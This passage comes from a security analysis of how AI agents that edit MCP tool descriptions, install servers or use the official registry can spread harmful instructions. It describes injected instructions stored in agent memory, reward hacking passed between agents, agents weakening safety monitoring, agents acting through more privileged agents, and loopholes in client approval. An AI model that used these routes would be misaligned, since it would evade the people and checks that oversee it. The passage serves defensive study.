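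In one failure, ExpG had examples of only successful calls to a tool that changes medical appointments, and every doctor's name in them included a title. It produced guidance that the agent should always use a title such as "Dr.". The agent then added "Dr." to the name of a doctor stored in the system without a title, and the call failed. More examples would not have helped if they had all included titles. Under ExpG's rules, guidance based only on successful calls would probably go into the prompt rather than the schema.

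Such errors seem to be uncommon in ExpG, since human reviewers judged 98.7% of the guidance they inspected to be reliable. Some of its guidance also usefully mentions other tools. For example, the guidance for a word-counting tool is to find the file with `ls` or `find` first. In the descriptions it wrote for Netflix, AT-AT's coding agent also told agents when to prefer other search tools. A ban on mentioning other tools would therefore remove helpful guidance too.

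Studies of skills and memory confirm that a rule's scope matters. Piao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?*, describe an instruction to create a summary file "when required" that was edited to require the file for every task. After the edit, the success rate rose by 5 points on the training tasks and fell by 5 on new ones. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that broad lessons did more harm outside their original context than specific ones, and that narrowing some harmful lessons reduced the harm while keeping the benefit.

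No published experiment appears to measure how often an agent causes harm through one tool by writing an overly broad rule into another tool's description.

### Text that an agent copies from an untrusted page

When an agent reads a web page, the text usually reaches the model as a tool's output. If the agent copies a sentence from the page into a tool description, the model in later sessions receives it as part of the tool's definition, with nothing to show where it came from.

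A malicious instruction can have more influence in a tool description than in a tool's output. Syed and Yasaei placed malicious instructions in different parts of the context of ten open-weight models. Against the five models trained specifically for agent work, the instructions succeeded in 53.3% of cases when they were in a tool description and 6.7% when they were in a tool's output. For the five general-purpose models, the rates were 46.0% and 16.7%.

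The paper describes the instructions as the same in both places, but the rates come from separate sets of 50 and 24 cases, so differences between the cases may explain part of the gap. Descriptions also had less influence than the system message, which contains the operator's standing instructions. On another benchmark, built from real MCP tools and run on ten models, malicious descriptions succeeded only 1.8% to 20.8% of the time, depending on the model.

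There is direct evidence that agents store untrusted instructions, but it doesn't cover tool descriptions. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in material that Hermes Agent read during a task. In the tests aimed at skills, the agent stored the hidden instruction in 58.3% of cases. In 61.7% of those, it followed the instruction in a later session, so about 36% of all attempts succeeded at both steps.

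The agent ran GPT-OSS-120B with default settings, and nothing checked a new skill's content before the agent saved it. In some tests, the researchers placed the untrusted material in the agent's context instead of having the agent fetch it, so the rates may differ in practice. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) also cites earlier work in which malicious web pages caused search agents to store instructions that changed their later behaviour.

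*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that skill descriptions, like tool descriptions, reach the model even if the agent never uses the skill. The paper also cites a survey of 142,836 published skills, of which 17,822 (12.5%) referred to untrusted outside sources of instructions.

Tool-building agents have similar opportunities to copy such text. Alita builds tools from code it finds online, and ContDa rewrites tool descriptions based on the tools' output. But no published experiment appears to have traced an instruction from an untrusted page into an agent-written tool description and measured its effect.

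### Guidance that serves an aim users do not share

An agent might also deliberately write a description to make other agents serve its own aim. There appears to be no published case or experiment of an agent doing this with a tool description. The closest research concerns memory, shared files and plans.

*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) studies an agent with a harmful goal that it cannot achieve in its current session. The agent can write to memory or files, and the experiment tests whether a later agent without that goal will carry it out. This setup comes closest to a description with a hidden purpose. But because the first agent starts with the harmful goal, the experiment cannot show how often agents develop one.

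Other experiments involve reward hacking, in which an agent gets a good score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), agents that had learned to reward hack in training wrote plans for coding agents that had not. The plans included reward-hacking strategies, which the coding agents carried out. The behaviour also spread through shared memory, most strongly to Qwen3-235B and Claude Opus 4.7 and less to Claude Opus 5.

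*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports causal evidence that cheating spread among agents that could open a file listing their teammates' submissions. In some conditions, the file contained a cheat that the tests had accepted. Cheating can spread this way without any agent intending it. An agent that used successful runs to improve a shared tool description could spread a shortcut in the same way.

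### Could the agent not simply act badly itself?

Checking the tool descriptions an agent writes adds little protection when the same agent writes and uses them within one session, with the same permissions throughout. An agent that can write a harmful description can often call tools as well, so it could act on a harmful aim directly.

But the objection assumes that the agent writing the description would itself do the harm. In the kettle example, the assistant starts only the returns the supervisor wants, and the agent that edits the description starts none. The harm comes later, when the assistant applies the rule to other orders. Liang and colleagues' results fit this pattern, since without their notes the same models almost never skipped the checks.

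*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) offers a way to separate harm caused by stored text from harm the agent would have done anyway. An agent works through 21 tasks, some malicious and some harmless. The conversation resets between tasks, but the agent keeps and revises its skills. The last three tasks are harmless and test what the agent does in a new session. A second run repeats the tasks with the original skills unchanged, and only harm beyond the level in that run counts as an effect of the revised skills.

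Stored text can also make later agents less careful. In *Experience Rot*, agents without experience of a task searched the documentation in every run when they needed it to find the right fields, and in 70% of runs when a number had changed its meaning. Agents with stored experience, even if it was out of date, searched in at most 6% of runs. An agent might rely on a confidently worded tool description in the same way, though the experiment did not test this.

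An agent with a harmful aim could also use a description to act through agents that have permissions it lacks. Suppose the shop has a documentation agent that can edit tool descriptions but cannot issue refunds. It could write a sentence that leads the customer assistant to issue them. In Microsoft's scenario, the outside server similarly obtains invoices through an agent that has access to them. Restricting which tools an agent can call is therefore not enough if the agent can still edit descriptions that more privileged agents read.

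Finally, users may be less likely to notice a harmful description than a harmful action. A client may ask for confirmation before a tool call, but users seldom see the descriptions that led the model to make it. The call can also look routine. A supervisor who sees only that the shop's assistant started a return after a complaint has no reason to suspect the description of `orders_lookup`.

### What people can find by reading the text

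A harmful instruction in a written description is easier to check and remove than a harmful tendency in a model's weights. People can read the description, compare it with an approved version, and test the agent with and without it. They can also delete a bad sentence, whereas removing a tendency from the weights usually requires more training.

Microsoft advises companies to "treat tool descriptions as system prompts", review changes for critical agents, and look for commands that do not belong in documentation. A reviewer who followed this advice would probably notice the kettle rule. But many legitimate descriptions also contain commands, such as "Use this when a customer asks where an order is", so the reviewer still has to judge whether each command is appropriate.

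Automated detectors can miss harmful text that does not look like a command. Dash and colleagues tested four detectors on material containing instructions for an agent's memory. The best one caught 84.4% of the attacks with recognizable commands or similar signals, but only 42.5% of those that resembled ordinary facts or past experience. Li and colleagues' malicious descriptions were even harder to find. One scanner flagged as few as 0.3% of them, and another detector flagged 22.0% or 31.4%, depending on the model it used. However, Li and colleagues had optimized these descriptions to avoid detection, which an agent would not do if it wrote a bad rule by accident.

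Even a careful reader may be unable to predict what an edit will do. Liang and colleagues found that ratings of a note's scope did not consistently predict how often it led to unsafe actions. In Piao and colleagues' study, a judge model that read only the text of finished skills correctly picked the one that did better in tests in 108 of 126 pairs. It was much worse at judging single edits. For example, it predicted that two edits would do harm, but one raised the success rate on new tasks by 10 points and the other lowered it by 5.

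Piao and colleagues therefore test each edit in their own system before accepting it. If R is the number of tasks that the edit fixes and B the number it breaks, they calculate

u = R − 2B

and accept the edit only if u is greater than 0. In the shop's earlier test, a longer description of `orders_lookup` produced 24 more correct lookups and 60 fewer correct returns. If these were exactly the requests that the edit fixed and broke, its score would be 24 − 2 × 60 = −96, and the system would reject it.

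Deleting a harmful sentence may not undo all its effects. Dash and colleagues warn that an agent that improves its own skills can treat every error-free run as confirmation and build later revisions around a harmful step. An operator who removes the sentence should also check what the agent wrote while it was in use.

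## Agents that install and configure MCP servers themselves

An agent that connects an MCP server gains tool definitions that it usually did not write. It still makes choices that a person used to make, such as which server to use and whether to keep it for later sessions. The risk depends on which servers the agent can choose from and who has to approve its choice.

### Docker: choosing from a curated catalogue

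Docker, a company whose software runs programs in containers, also offers a gateway that sits between MCP clients and servers. According to Docker's *Dynamic MCP*, the gateway gives a connected agent six management tools:

| Tool | What the agent can do with it |
|---|---|
| `mcp-find` | Search the catalogue by server name or description |
| `mcp-add` | Add a server to the current session |
| `mcp-config-set` | Change a server's settings |
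| `mcp-remove` | Remove a server from the session |
| `mcp-exec` | Run one of the session's tools by name |
| `code-mode` | Combine tools from several servers in a new tool, using JavaScript |

The feature is experimental, but it is on by default for anyone who uses Docker's MCP Toolkit.

In a demonstration by Docker (2025), a user asks an agent for the DuckDuckGo search engine's server. The agent finds it with `mcp-find` and calls `mcp-add`. The gateway downloads the server and starts it in a container, and the agent runs a web search in the same conversation. Nobody edits a configuration file or restarts the client. When the agent adds the server for Notion, a note-taking service, the gateway asks the user to authorize access because the service needs an account, not because the agent has gained new tools.

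With `code-mode`, the agent supplies a list of servers and a name for the new tool. The gateway creates a sandbox that can reach those servers' tools and registers the new tool in the session. The agent's code can affect the outside world only through the chosen servers' tools, though it can do anything those tools allow. Docker does not yet consider this feature reliable enough for general use.

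The servers and tools an agent adds are available only for the current session. The next session starts with the servers in the user's profile, a saved selection that the agent's additions don't change. Docker does not specify whether settings made with `mcp-config-set` also disappear. Ending the session doesn't undo changes the tools made, such as deleting a database row.

The agent can add only servers that are in the catalogue, so the people who run the catalogue decide before the conversation starts which servers are available. Docker says that it builds, signs and maintains every server in its own catalogue, and a company can set up a private catalogue instead. The gateway handles passwords and other credentials and restricts each container's resources.

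However, the curators do not decide which servers an agent uses together. Docker's catalogue had over 270 servers in November 2025, which makes more than 36,000 possible pairs, far too many to assess one by one. A database server and a web search server may each be harmless alone, but together they could let an agent read customer records and include parts of them in search queries.

Docker also describes an option that hides a new server's tools from the `tools/list` response. The agent finds them with a search tool and runs them through `mcp-exec`, so a client that checks only `tools/list` for changes would miss these definitions.

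### Octomind: saving a server for later sessions

Octomind gives its agent more freedom. The agent can use a tool named `mcp` to add a server, by supplying a web address or a local launch command, and then enable it. The tool's `persist` action saves the server's configuration on the user's computer and makes the server available to the agent's current role in future sessions. Octomind's *Use Case* advertises that the agent can add and remove servers "without human intervention". The workflow it describes does not include a vetted catalogue.

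In one example, a user asks the agent to check which tools would be useful for a project and set them up. The agent reads the project's files and finds a program written in Rust, a PostgreSQL database and issues on GitHub. It connects three servers and reports what it did.

The project's files therefore influence which programs the agent starts. If an attacker put misleading instructions in one of them, Docker's agent could at worst add an unsuitable server from the catalogue, but Octomind's agent could connect to an address the attacker chose, unless the model detected the problem or the user's system blocked the connection.

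The agent may have needed the GitHub server for only one question, but because the configuration is saved, later sessions in the same role will still have the server, with whatever tool definitions it sends by then. The configuration file also bypasses the team's review, as a Claude Code entry in the home directory does.

When adding a server, the agent can limit it to certain tools by listing exact names, such as `github_list_issues`, or by using a pattern, such as `github_*`. A list of exact names should block any tool that the server later adds under another name, while the pattern would allow any new tool whose name starts with `github_`. Neither would block an already allowed tool whose description or behaviour has changed.

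### Claude Code: how long an approval lasts

Before Claude Code uses servers from a project's `.mcp.json` file, it normally asks the user whether to trust the folder and then whether to use the project's servers. In a folder the user has not trusted, it ignores approvals contained in the repository, which gives some protection against projects that include approval for their own servers. In non-interactive runs, which scripts often start, Claude Code cannot ask about the servers and loads them anyway.

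Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (Kev Breen, August 2026) describes a problem with how Claude Code handles trusted folders. A maintainer trusts a project and, months later, switches to a contributor's branch to review it. The branch contains an `.mcp.json` file that adds a server whose launch command starts a harmful program. Breen reports that Claude Code ran the command as soon as it opened, without asking the maintainer again and before they had typed anything.

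Anthropic replied that this was "working as designed". In its view, trusting a folder covers the repository's configuration and anything the user later checks out there, including other branches. The trust prompt is not meant to protect against malicious changes to a repository the user already trusts. Anthropic compared this to Workspace Trust in Microsoft's VS Code, which also doesn't ask again when a folder's contents change.

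Breen accepts that the behaviour fits Anthropic's rules but thinks the rules are wrong. He argues that trusting a repository is different from trusting every branch that anyone proposes for it. The difference matters more for an agent than for a text editor, because opening the agent can start programs.

According to Anthropic's documentation, interactive sessions prompt the user before using a project's servers, but Breen's account does not fully match this. If Breen had earlier chosen to approve all of the project's servers, that would explain the difference, but Breen does not mention doing so.

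In *MCP Config Swap*, the security tester Belt found that when a user approved a server, Claude Code showed the server's launch command but stored only its name. If someone later changed the command and kept the name, Claude Code ran the new program without asking again. Belt confirmed this on version 2.1.63. Anthropic closed the report as informative, reasoning that anyone who can change a project's `.mcp.json` already has significant trust within that project.

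Anthropic has since changed Claude Code to accept approvals from one kind of local settings file only after the user trusts the folder. Before version 2.1.207, it accepted them even in folders the user had never trusted. The change affects who can approve a server, but not how long the approval lasts. None of the additions and behaviour changes that Anthropic lists for 30 October to 10 November makes Claude Code ask for approval again when an approved server's entry changes.

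Other companies disagree about whether an agent should ask again. The security company Mindgard reported similar behaviour in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI in February 2026, and all three companies closed the reports without treating it as a vulnerability. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* points out that Cursor had fixed the same kind of flaw in 2025. VS Code asks users to confirm their trust when an MCP server's configuration changes, a check that Anthropic's comparison with VS Code leaves out.

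OpenAI objected that repeated questions could lead to approval fatigue, where users accept everything without reading it. Mindgard answers that project configurations rarely change, so users would seldom see the question. That seems right for projects where people maintain the configuration. But an agent that adds and adjusts servers as part of its work would trigger the question much more often, which would make OpenAI's objection stronger.

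### Approving a name and approving exact content

Let n be a server's name and c the rest of its configuration entry, such as its launch command or web address. Under approval by name, the client keeps a list N of approved names and starts the server if

n ∈ N.

Under approval by content, it keeps a list A of approved pairs and starts the server only if

(n, c) ∈ A.

Suppose the shop's project has a server named `orders`, which starts the program `orders.js`. The user approves it, and an agent later changes the entry to start `export.js`. If the client approves servers by name, it starts `export.js` because `orders` is still on the approved list. If it approves them by content, it asks the user again because the changed entry doesn't match the approved one.

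Approving the exact entry still does not cover everything that the server does. An entry can launch a package from the internet, and Breen warns that the harmful code may then be in the package while the entry looks normal. The table shows which changes would lead to a new question if the client checked the name, the whole entry or the tool definitions:

| Change | Name | Whole entry | Tool definitions |
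|---|---|---|---|
| A new server under a new name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same name with a different launch command | No | Yes | Only if the definitions differ |
| The same command with a new version of the program | No | No | Only if the definitions differ |
| The same web address with a rewritten tool description | No | No | Yes |

Checking tool definitions is not a substitute for checking the server's configuration entry, because a harmful program can offer exactly the same definitions as the program it replaces. It can also do harm as soon as it starts, before the client has received any definitions. Clients can check both the entry and the definitions by storing a hash of each approved text and comparing it with a hash of the current text.

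### When the agent has standing permission to edit files

Anthropic has also argued that users can stop a harmful configuration before it takes effect. In April 2026, the security company OX Security criticized the official MCP software kits because they start a local server by running whatever command its configuration contains. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* quotes Anthropic's reply that this "requires explicit user permission for the file change".

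OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* classes five coding tools as vulnerable, including Claude Code and Cursor. Of the five, only Windsurf could be exploited without any action by the user.

Whether users really make this decision depends on the permissions they have already given the agent. Claude Code treats `.mcp.json` and `.claude.json` as protected files, with special rules for edits. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, in a version from September 2026, sets out who decides when the agent wants to change one:

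| Permission mode | Who decides on the change |
|---|---|
| Manual | The user |
| Accept edits | The user, even though most other file edits in the project need no approval |
| Auto | A second model |
| Don't ask | Nobody, because Claude Code refuses the change |
| Bypass permissions | Nobody, because Claude Code allows the change |

In plan mode, the result depends on which other modes are available.

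Anthropic's argument holds in "accept edits" mode, where a user who has given the agent standing permission to edit the project's files must still approve a change to `.mcp.json`. The user must approve the change even if a rule in the settings allows such edits in advance.

The argument does not hold in auto mode, where a second model, rather than the user, reviews the change. Anthropic says auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in VS Code. The second model is meant to block actions that go beyond the user's request, but Anthropic warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety. In bypass mode, which Anthropic recommends only for isolated environments, the agent can change the file without review.

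There is some evidence that agents change their surroundings during routine work. The security company Irregular reported this from a test in September, and in October 2026 OpenAI described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. Neither report concerned tool definitions, so they do not show how often an agent would add or change an MCP server without being asked.

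Asking permission before the agent edits a file also doesn't protect the user when the change comes from someone else. In Breen's scenario, the user switches to another branch, and the new `.mcp.json` comes with it. Claude Code doesn't ask for permission to edit the file because the agent hasn't edited anything. A colleague may have reviewed the change if it is already part of the main project, but otherwise perhaps nobody has.

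These gaps could combine. In the shop, an agent in auto mode might change the launch command of the `orders` server to fix a connection problem, and the second model might allow it. If Claude Code still compares only names, it would start the new program without asking in the next session, and also in the sessions of colleagues who had approved `orders` and then downloaded the change. No published test appears to cover this whole sequence.

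Claude Code also lets the agent extend the application with "mods", add-ons whose code Claude Code runs. Since 9 November, mods that the agent writes turn on in auto and bypass modes without the user's approval. A mod's own tool calls also no longer trigger permission prompts, even if the user has set a rule that requires them. Rules that forbid an action still apply to these calls, so a user who wants a firm limit has to forbid the action.

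## The official MCP registry, which does not record tool definitions

The official MCP Registry is meant to supply data to the catalogues that agents and users search for MCP servers to install. Its maintainers opened it as a preview on 8 September 2025, and Model Context Protocol (2025) describes it as the central place where publishers keep "self-reported information" about their servers. Marketplaces and company catalogues can copy this information, add ratings or security checks, and pass the result to applications. The registry stores no program code. It is still a preview, and Model Context Protocol's *Registry Charter*, dated April 2026, sets no date for general release.

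### What a publisher submits

A publisher describes a server in a file named `server.json`. If the shop from the earlier examples listed its order server, the main part of the file could be:

```json
{
  "name": "com.example/orders",
  "title": "Shop orders",
  "description": "Look up orders and start returns",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "remotes": [
    {
      "type": "streamable-http",
      "url": "https://mcp.example.com/orders"
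    }
  ]
}
```

This server runs on the shop's computers, so its entry gives a web address. For a server that users run themselves, the entry points to a package in a registry such as npm or PyPI.

The `description` field describes the whole server in at most 100 characters. The entry does not define `orders_lookup` or `returns_start`, and a client receives those definitions only after it connects and sends a `tools/list` request.

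Publishers may add up to 4 KB of custom metadata, according to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*. That is enough for perhaps six definitions the size of the shop's order-lookup tool. In an example from the software company Stacklok, this metadata lists the names of a server's tools but not their descriptions or schemas.

The maintainers have considered recording tool definitions. Their meeting notes from October 2025 record "skepticism" that fixed definitions would be a comprehensive security solution (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The maintainers thought the definitions would be more useful for helping people find servers, and chose to let publishers experiment with tool lists in the custom metadata first.

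The project has since approved Server Cards, documents in which remote servers describe themselves (Model Context Protocol lists the proposal as final). These cards will not supply the missing tool definitions. dsp-ant (2026) explains in *Add experimental Server Cards support (SEP-2127)* that they deliberately omit tools, which clients still have to request from the running server.

A reasonable argument for omitting tool definitions is that a server's tools can change and different callers may see different ones, so a stored list may be incomplete or out of date. Other catalogues do store them. Google Cloud's *JSON schemas* requires anyone who registers an MCP server to include its tool list, in the same form as a `tools/list` response and up to 10 KB. A stored list can't prove that the server still sends the same text, but clients can compare it with what they receive.

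### What the registry checks

The registry mainly checks whether publishers control the names they use:

| Part of the entry | What the registry checks | What it does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Server name | Control of the GitHub account or web domain in the name | Who or what wrote the entry |
| Package from npm, PyPI, NuGet or a container library | Whether the package contains the server's name | Whether the code is safe |
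| MCPB bundle (a packaged server in one file) | Whether its address contains "mcp" | Whether the file matches its stated hash |
| Remote address | Nothing about who controls it | Whether it belongs to the publisher |
| Version | Whether the version string is new for this server | Whether the new version does the same job |

A publisher who logs in through GitHub as `alice` can use server names that begin with `io.github.alice/`. Only an owner of a GitHub organization can publish under the organization's name. To use names that begin with `com.example/`, the publisher puts a public key in a DNS record for `example.com` or in a file on that website, and logs in with the matching private key. The Model Context Protocol authentication guide gives these rules.

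The package check prevents people from registering somebody else's package as their own, because the package has to name the registry entry. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types*, clients check the hash of an MCPB bundle before installing it, but the registry does not.

Remote servers have no equivalent protection. The Model Context Protocol guide to remote servers says that the registry does not verify that the publisher controls the server's address, however the publisher logged in. A stranger could therefore list the shop's address under a different server name.

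Under the Model Context Protocol versioning rules, the text of a version cannot change once a publisher has submitted it. A later version can have a different description, package or address under the same server name. The registry keeps the earlier record, so anyone can compare the two.

The registry leaves security scanning to software libraries and to the catalogues that copy its data (Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*). But the shop's server has no package for a software library to scan, and a catalogue that reads only the registry entry will not see the server's tool descriptions. Someone has to connect to the server to inspect them.

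Moderation happens mostly after publication. Maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work, but they leave up servers with security vulnerabilities. *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* advises users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". A removed entry normally remains available with the status "deleted", and the operators of each downstream catalogue decide whether to drop it.

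### Can anyone tell that an agent published a server?

The registry's checks do not distinguish agents from people. A login shows control of an account or a key, so an agent with the right credentials can publish as the owner of that account or key. The documented entries have no standard field for agent authorship, though publishers could disclose it in the custom metadata. The terms of service (Model Context Protocol, 2025) require users to be at least 18 and prohibit malicious or misleading entries, but have no rule for entries written by agents.

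The maintainers also provide a GitHub workflow that automatically tests a server, publishes its package and submits the registry entry whenever someone pushes a version tag. An agent with permission to push tags could start the workflow. If the workflow has an organization's token, code running in it could publish new versions of every server under that organization's name.

A publisher can set its GitHub account to require a person's approval for each release. The Model Context Protocol guide calls this the strongest of its recommended protections, but the registry doesn't require it.

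### A census of 21,643 servers

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the whole registry in August 2026. It held 21,643 servers and 72,606 version records, none with tool definitions. Kraishan compared the short server descriptions, packages and remote addresses that the records did contain.

Versions could be compared only for the 8,900 servers that had at least two. The last column below shows each count as a share of the whole registry.

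| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 | Share of all 21,643 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to the blurb, packages or addresses | 4,547 | 51.1% | 21.0% |
| At least one silent change | about 3,612 | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Rewritten blurb | 3,242 | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| Remote address moved to a different host | 370 | 4.2% | 1.7% |

Kraishan calls a change "silent" if the identifiers stay the same while the meaning or destination changes. Every rewritten blurb counts, even if the publisher only corrected its spelling. About nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had a rewritten blurb. Anyone who compares the records can see silent changes, but MCP does not notify clients that have already installed the server.

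The 370 servers that moved to a different host are more worrying, because the same name now leads to a different computer. Kraishan believes that most of these moves are routine, such as a change of hosting company. Neither a client nor the registry can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

Half of the servers that changed did so on the first day. Kraishan concludes that a typical review at installation was already out of date that day. This seems too strong, because the measurement appears to start when a publisher first lists the server, and many publishers may correct their entries soon afterward, before most users install anything.

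### What the census found in the code

Kraishan also fetched source code for 14,353 servers and scanned it for eight kinds of weakness. One was tool poisoning, meaning instructions to the model hidden in a tool's name, description or other metadata. The scanner recovered 69,027 tool definitions from the code and found no poisoning. This result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 0.027% of servers, assuming the scanner would have detected every case.

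The scanner looks for a few kinds of wording, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, hide actions from the user or read files that contain passwords. It would probably miss the shop's kettle rule, which told the assistant to start returns without asking for confirmation. There were also no flagged cases for a person to check, so the scanner's accuracy at detecting poisoning is unknown.

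The definitions came from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. Counting each of those repositories as one server raises the upper limit to about 0.09%, again assuming perfect detection. The result is good evidence that crude, published forms of the attack are rare in open code, but weak evidence about subtler forms. It provides no evidence about descriptions that a remote server reads from a database at runtime.

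For the other seven weaknesses, Kraishan measured the scanner's precision, the share of its findings that are real. One person checked 42 findings of each kind, 294 in total, and judged 165 of them real:

precision = 165 / 294 ≈ 0.56.

The scanner's accuracy varied widely by kind of finding. It was right about unpinned software dependencies in 39 of 42 cases, but about command injection, where outside input can run as a command, in only 7 of 42. The pooled figure of 0.56 comes from a sample with equal numbers of each kind, so it is not the share of all findings that are real. Weighting each kind by the number of servers it affected gives about 0.68.

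Kraishan therefore corrects each kind separately. If the scanner flags k of n servers and its precision for that weakness is ρ, the corrected share is

(k / n) × ρ.

The scanner flagged 1,373 of the 14,353 servers (9.57%) for accepting network connections without adequate protection. Its precision for this weakness was 30/42, so the corrected share is 6.83%. Correcting for precision also lowers the share of servers with command injection from 1.06% to 0.18%, and the share with a severe weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%.

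All of these corrections depend on one person's judgement. The rater followed written rules and counted undecidable cases as false alarms, so the corrected figures are conservative. There was no second rater, so it is not known how often another expert would have disagreed.

### Silent changes and severe weaknesses

Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a severe finding, which is different from 2.96 times the probability. For example, if 8% of servers without silent changes had a severe finding, this ratio would imply that about 20% of servers with silent changes did.

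The ratio does not show that silent changes cause weaknesses. Kraishan suggests that careless development may cause both. Remote hosting and project size could also explain the link, and the comparison adjusts for neither. A remote server has an address that can change, and it is also more likely to have the network weakness that dominates the severe findings. Larger projects have more code in which the scanner can find weaknesses, and they may also release more versions.

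A catalogue could still use frequent silent changes to decide which servers to inspect first. Kraishan found that popularity was a poor guide, since a project's number of GitHub stars had almost no correlation with its number of findings.

### An 89-day record of changes

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the registry through 120 snapshots between 30 April and 28 July 2026, as it grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers. Bharti hashed each full entry and, separately, its description, and counted a change whenever a hash differed from its earlier value.

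| Time since the starting snapshot | Entries with any change | Entries with a changed blurb | Any change, predicted from the daily rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 11.9% | 3.3% | 35.8% |
| 60 days | 16.3% | 5.5% | 58.7% |
| 89 days | 19.1% | 6.9% | 73.1% |

The 30-day result for any change is the most reliable because three separate 30-day periods gave similar results: 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%. The 89-day figures come from overlapping periods that all began when the registry was small.

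The predictions in the last column come from a common shortcut. On a typical day, 1.465% of entries changed. If every entry had the same independent chance of changing each day, the share that had changed at least once after t days would be

1 − (1 − 0.01465)ᵗ.

For t = 30, this gives 35.8%, three times the measured share. The formula overestimates the share because the same servers change repeatedly. For example, in a registry of 100 servers where one server changes every day and the others never do, the daily rate is 1%. The formula gives 26 changed servers after 30 days, but only one has changed.

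The real registry is less extreme, but its changes are also concentrated. Among 18,748 servers with enough observations, Bharti counted 15,805 changes, all from 4,652 servers. The busiest 5% accounted for 61% of the changes, while three-quarters of the servers did not change at all. Estimating how quickly a security review goes out of date from the daily rate of change would therefore greatly overstate the turnover.

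### Why rechecking the busiest servers misses most changes

Bharti tested whether rechecking mainly the servers that change most would catch later changes. The test ranked servers by their changes in an early period and counted how many later changes the top 5% accounted for. When servers were ranked by past changes to their blurbs, the top 5% included only about 20% of the existing servers whose blurbs later changed.

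Past changes do help to predict later ones. In one comparison, 13.8% of servers that had already changed their blurb did so again, against 2.8% of the others. But few servers have such a history. At one of the cut-off dates, only 613 of 12,193 servers had ever changed their blurb. Applying the two rates to these groups as a rough illustration gives:

| Group | Servers | Chance of a later change | Expected changes |
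|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier blurb change | 613 | 13.8% | 85 |
| No earlier blurb change | 11,580 | 2.8% | 324 |

Servers with a history account for 85 of the 409 expected changes, or 21%. A larger budget does not solve the problem, because there is no information to rank the remaining servers by.

Servers change most often soon after they appear, and about half of the servers that later changed their blurb had joined the registry after Bharti made the ranking. Counting these new servers lowers the coverage of the top 5% to about 10% of all servers with a changed blurb.

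Bharti recommends rechecking a blurb whenever its hash changes and regularly sweeping the whole registry. Hash changes would have required about 39 rechecks a day at the end of the study, and a weekly sweep of 19,000 servers would add about 2,700 a day. Bharti runs a commercial scanner for MCP servers and so has a financial interest in the subject, but published the data and code behind the main results. The second version of the paper corrects five claims from the first, including an estimate of about 20 rechecks a day.

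### A stable entry can hide a rewritten tool

Both studies measure changes in registry entries. Neither measures changes in the tool descriptions that models read. (Kraishan did recover tool definitions from source code, but only at one date, so there was no earlier version to compare.) These two kinds of text can change independently:

| Change to the shop's server | What a reader of the registry sees |
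|---|---|
| An agent adds the kettle rule to `orders_lookup` | Nothing |
| An agent adds a tool that issues refunds | Nothing, unless the publisher also submits a new entry |
| A person corrects a spelling mistake in the blurb | A new version with changed text |
| The shop moves the same program to another host | A new version with a changed address |

In the first two cases, the tools change while the registry entry can stay the same. In the last two, both studies would count a change even though the model receives the same tool definitions. Bharti's finding that three-quarters of entries never changed is therefore no evidence that three-quarters of servers kept the same tools. MCPEvol-Bench, which compared the tools themselves across versions of packaged servers, found much more change.

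If a registry entry lists an exact package version, and the package builds its tool definitions only from its own code, reinstalling that version should produce the same definitions. But an entry that gives only a web address does not determine what the server sends. About 36% of the version records in Kraishan's census listed a remote address.

Neither study identifies changes made by agents. Kraishan mentions a server with 1,159 published versions, which suggests automation, but an ordinary script could have produced them. Even perfect records of account ownership would not show which changes agents made, because agents and people can publish through the same account.

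### Open publication and curation

GitHub runs a catalogue with stricter entry requirements. According to GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers*, publishers first list their server in the official registry and then email GitHub to request inclusion, so GitHub can refuse a server before it appears. Companies can similarly vet servers for their own staff through a private registry. In the one described in JFrog's *Register Remote Custom MCP Servers*, registering a server counts as approving it, and only people with the necessary permissions can register one.

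One argument for open publication is that there are too many new servers and changes to review. During Bharti's study, the official registry gained about 174 servers a day, and existing entries changed about 178 times a day. If each review took half an hour, reviewing them all would take 22 people working eight hours every day. The registry's working group had four members in April 2026. A catalogue that reviews everything must therefore stay small, as Docker's did with about 270 servers, or employ many reviewers.

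Open publication also prevents one organization from deciding which servers people can find. An unknown developer can list a useful server immediately, and catalogues can apply their own standards to the same data. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* shows how a catalogue can add the date and result of a security scan to an entry.

But this arrangement protects users only if a later catalogue does the checking. An agent that installs servers straight from the official registry skips that step, although the maintainers intend applications to use other catalogues. For an agent that can read customer data or issue refunds, a small reviewed catalogue is safer, even if it lacks some useful servers.

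When a catalogue's curators approve a remote server, their approval does not cover later edits to the server's tool descriptions, and the same is true of an approved entry in `.mcp.json`. The curators will notice such edits only if they fetch the definitions again.

Kraishan proposes changes that would help both open and curated catalogues. The registry would store tool definitions with each version and publish a comparison that clients can read automatically. It would also treat a move to another host as a major change that requires the user's consent. The maintainers' doubt about fixed definitions still applies, since a server could register one definition and send another. But a client could detect the mismatch by checking the new definition against the registered one before passing it to the model.

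## Pinning tool definitions and comparing versions

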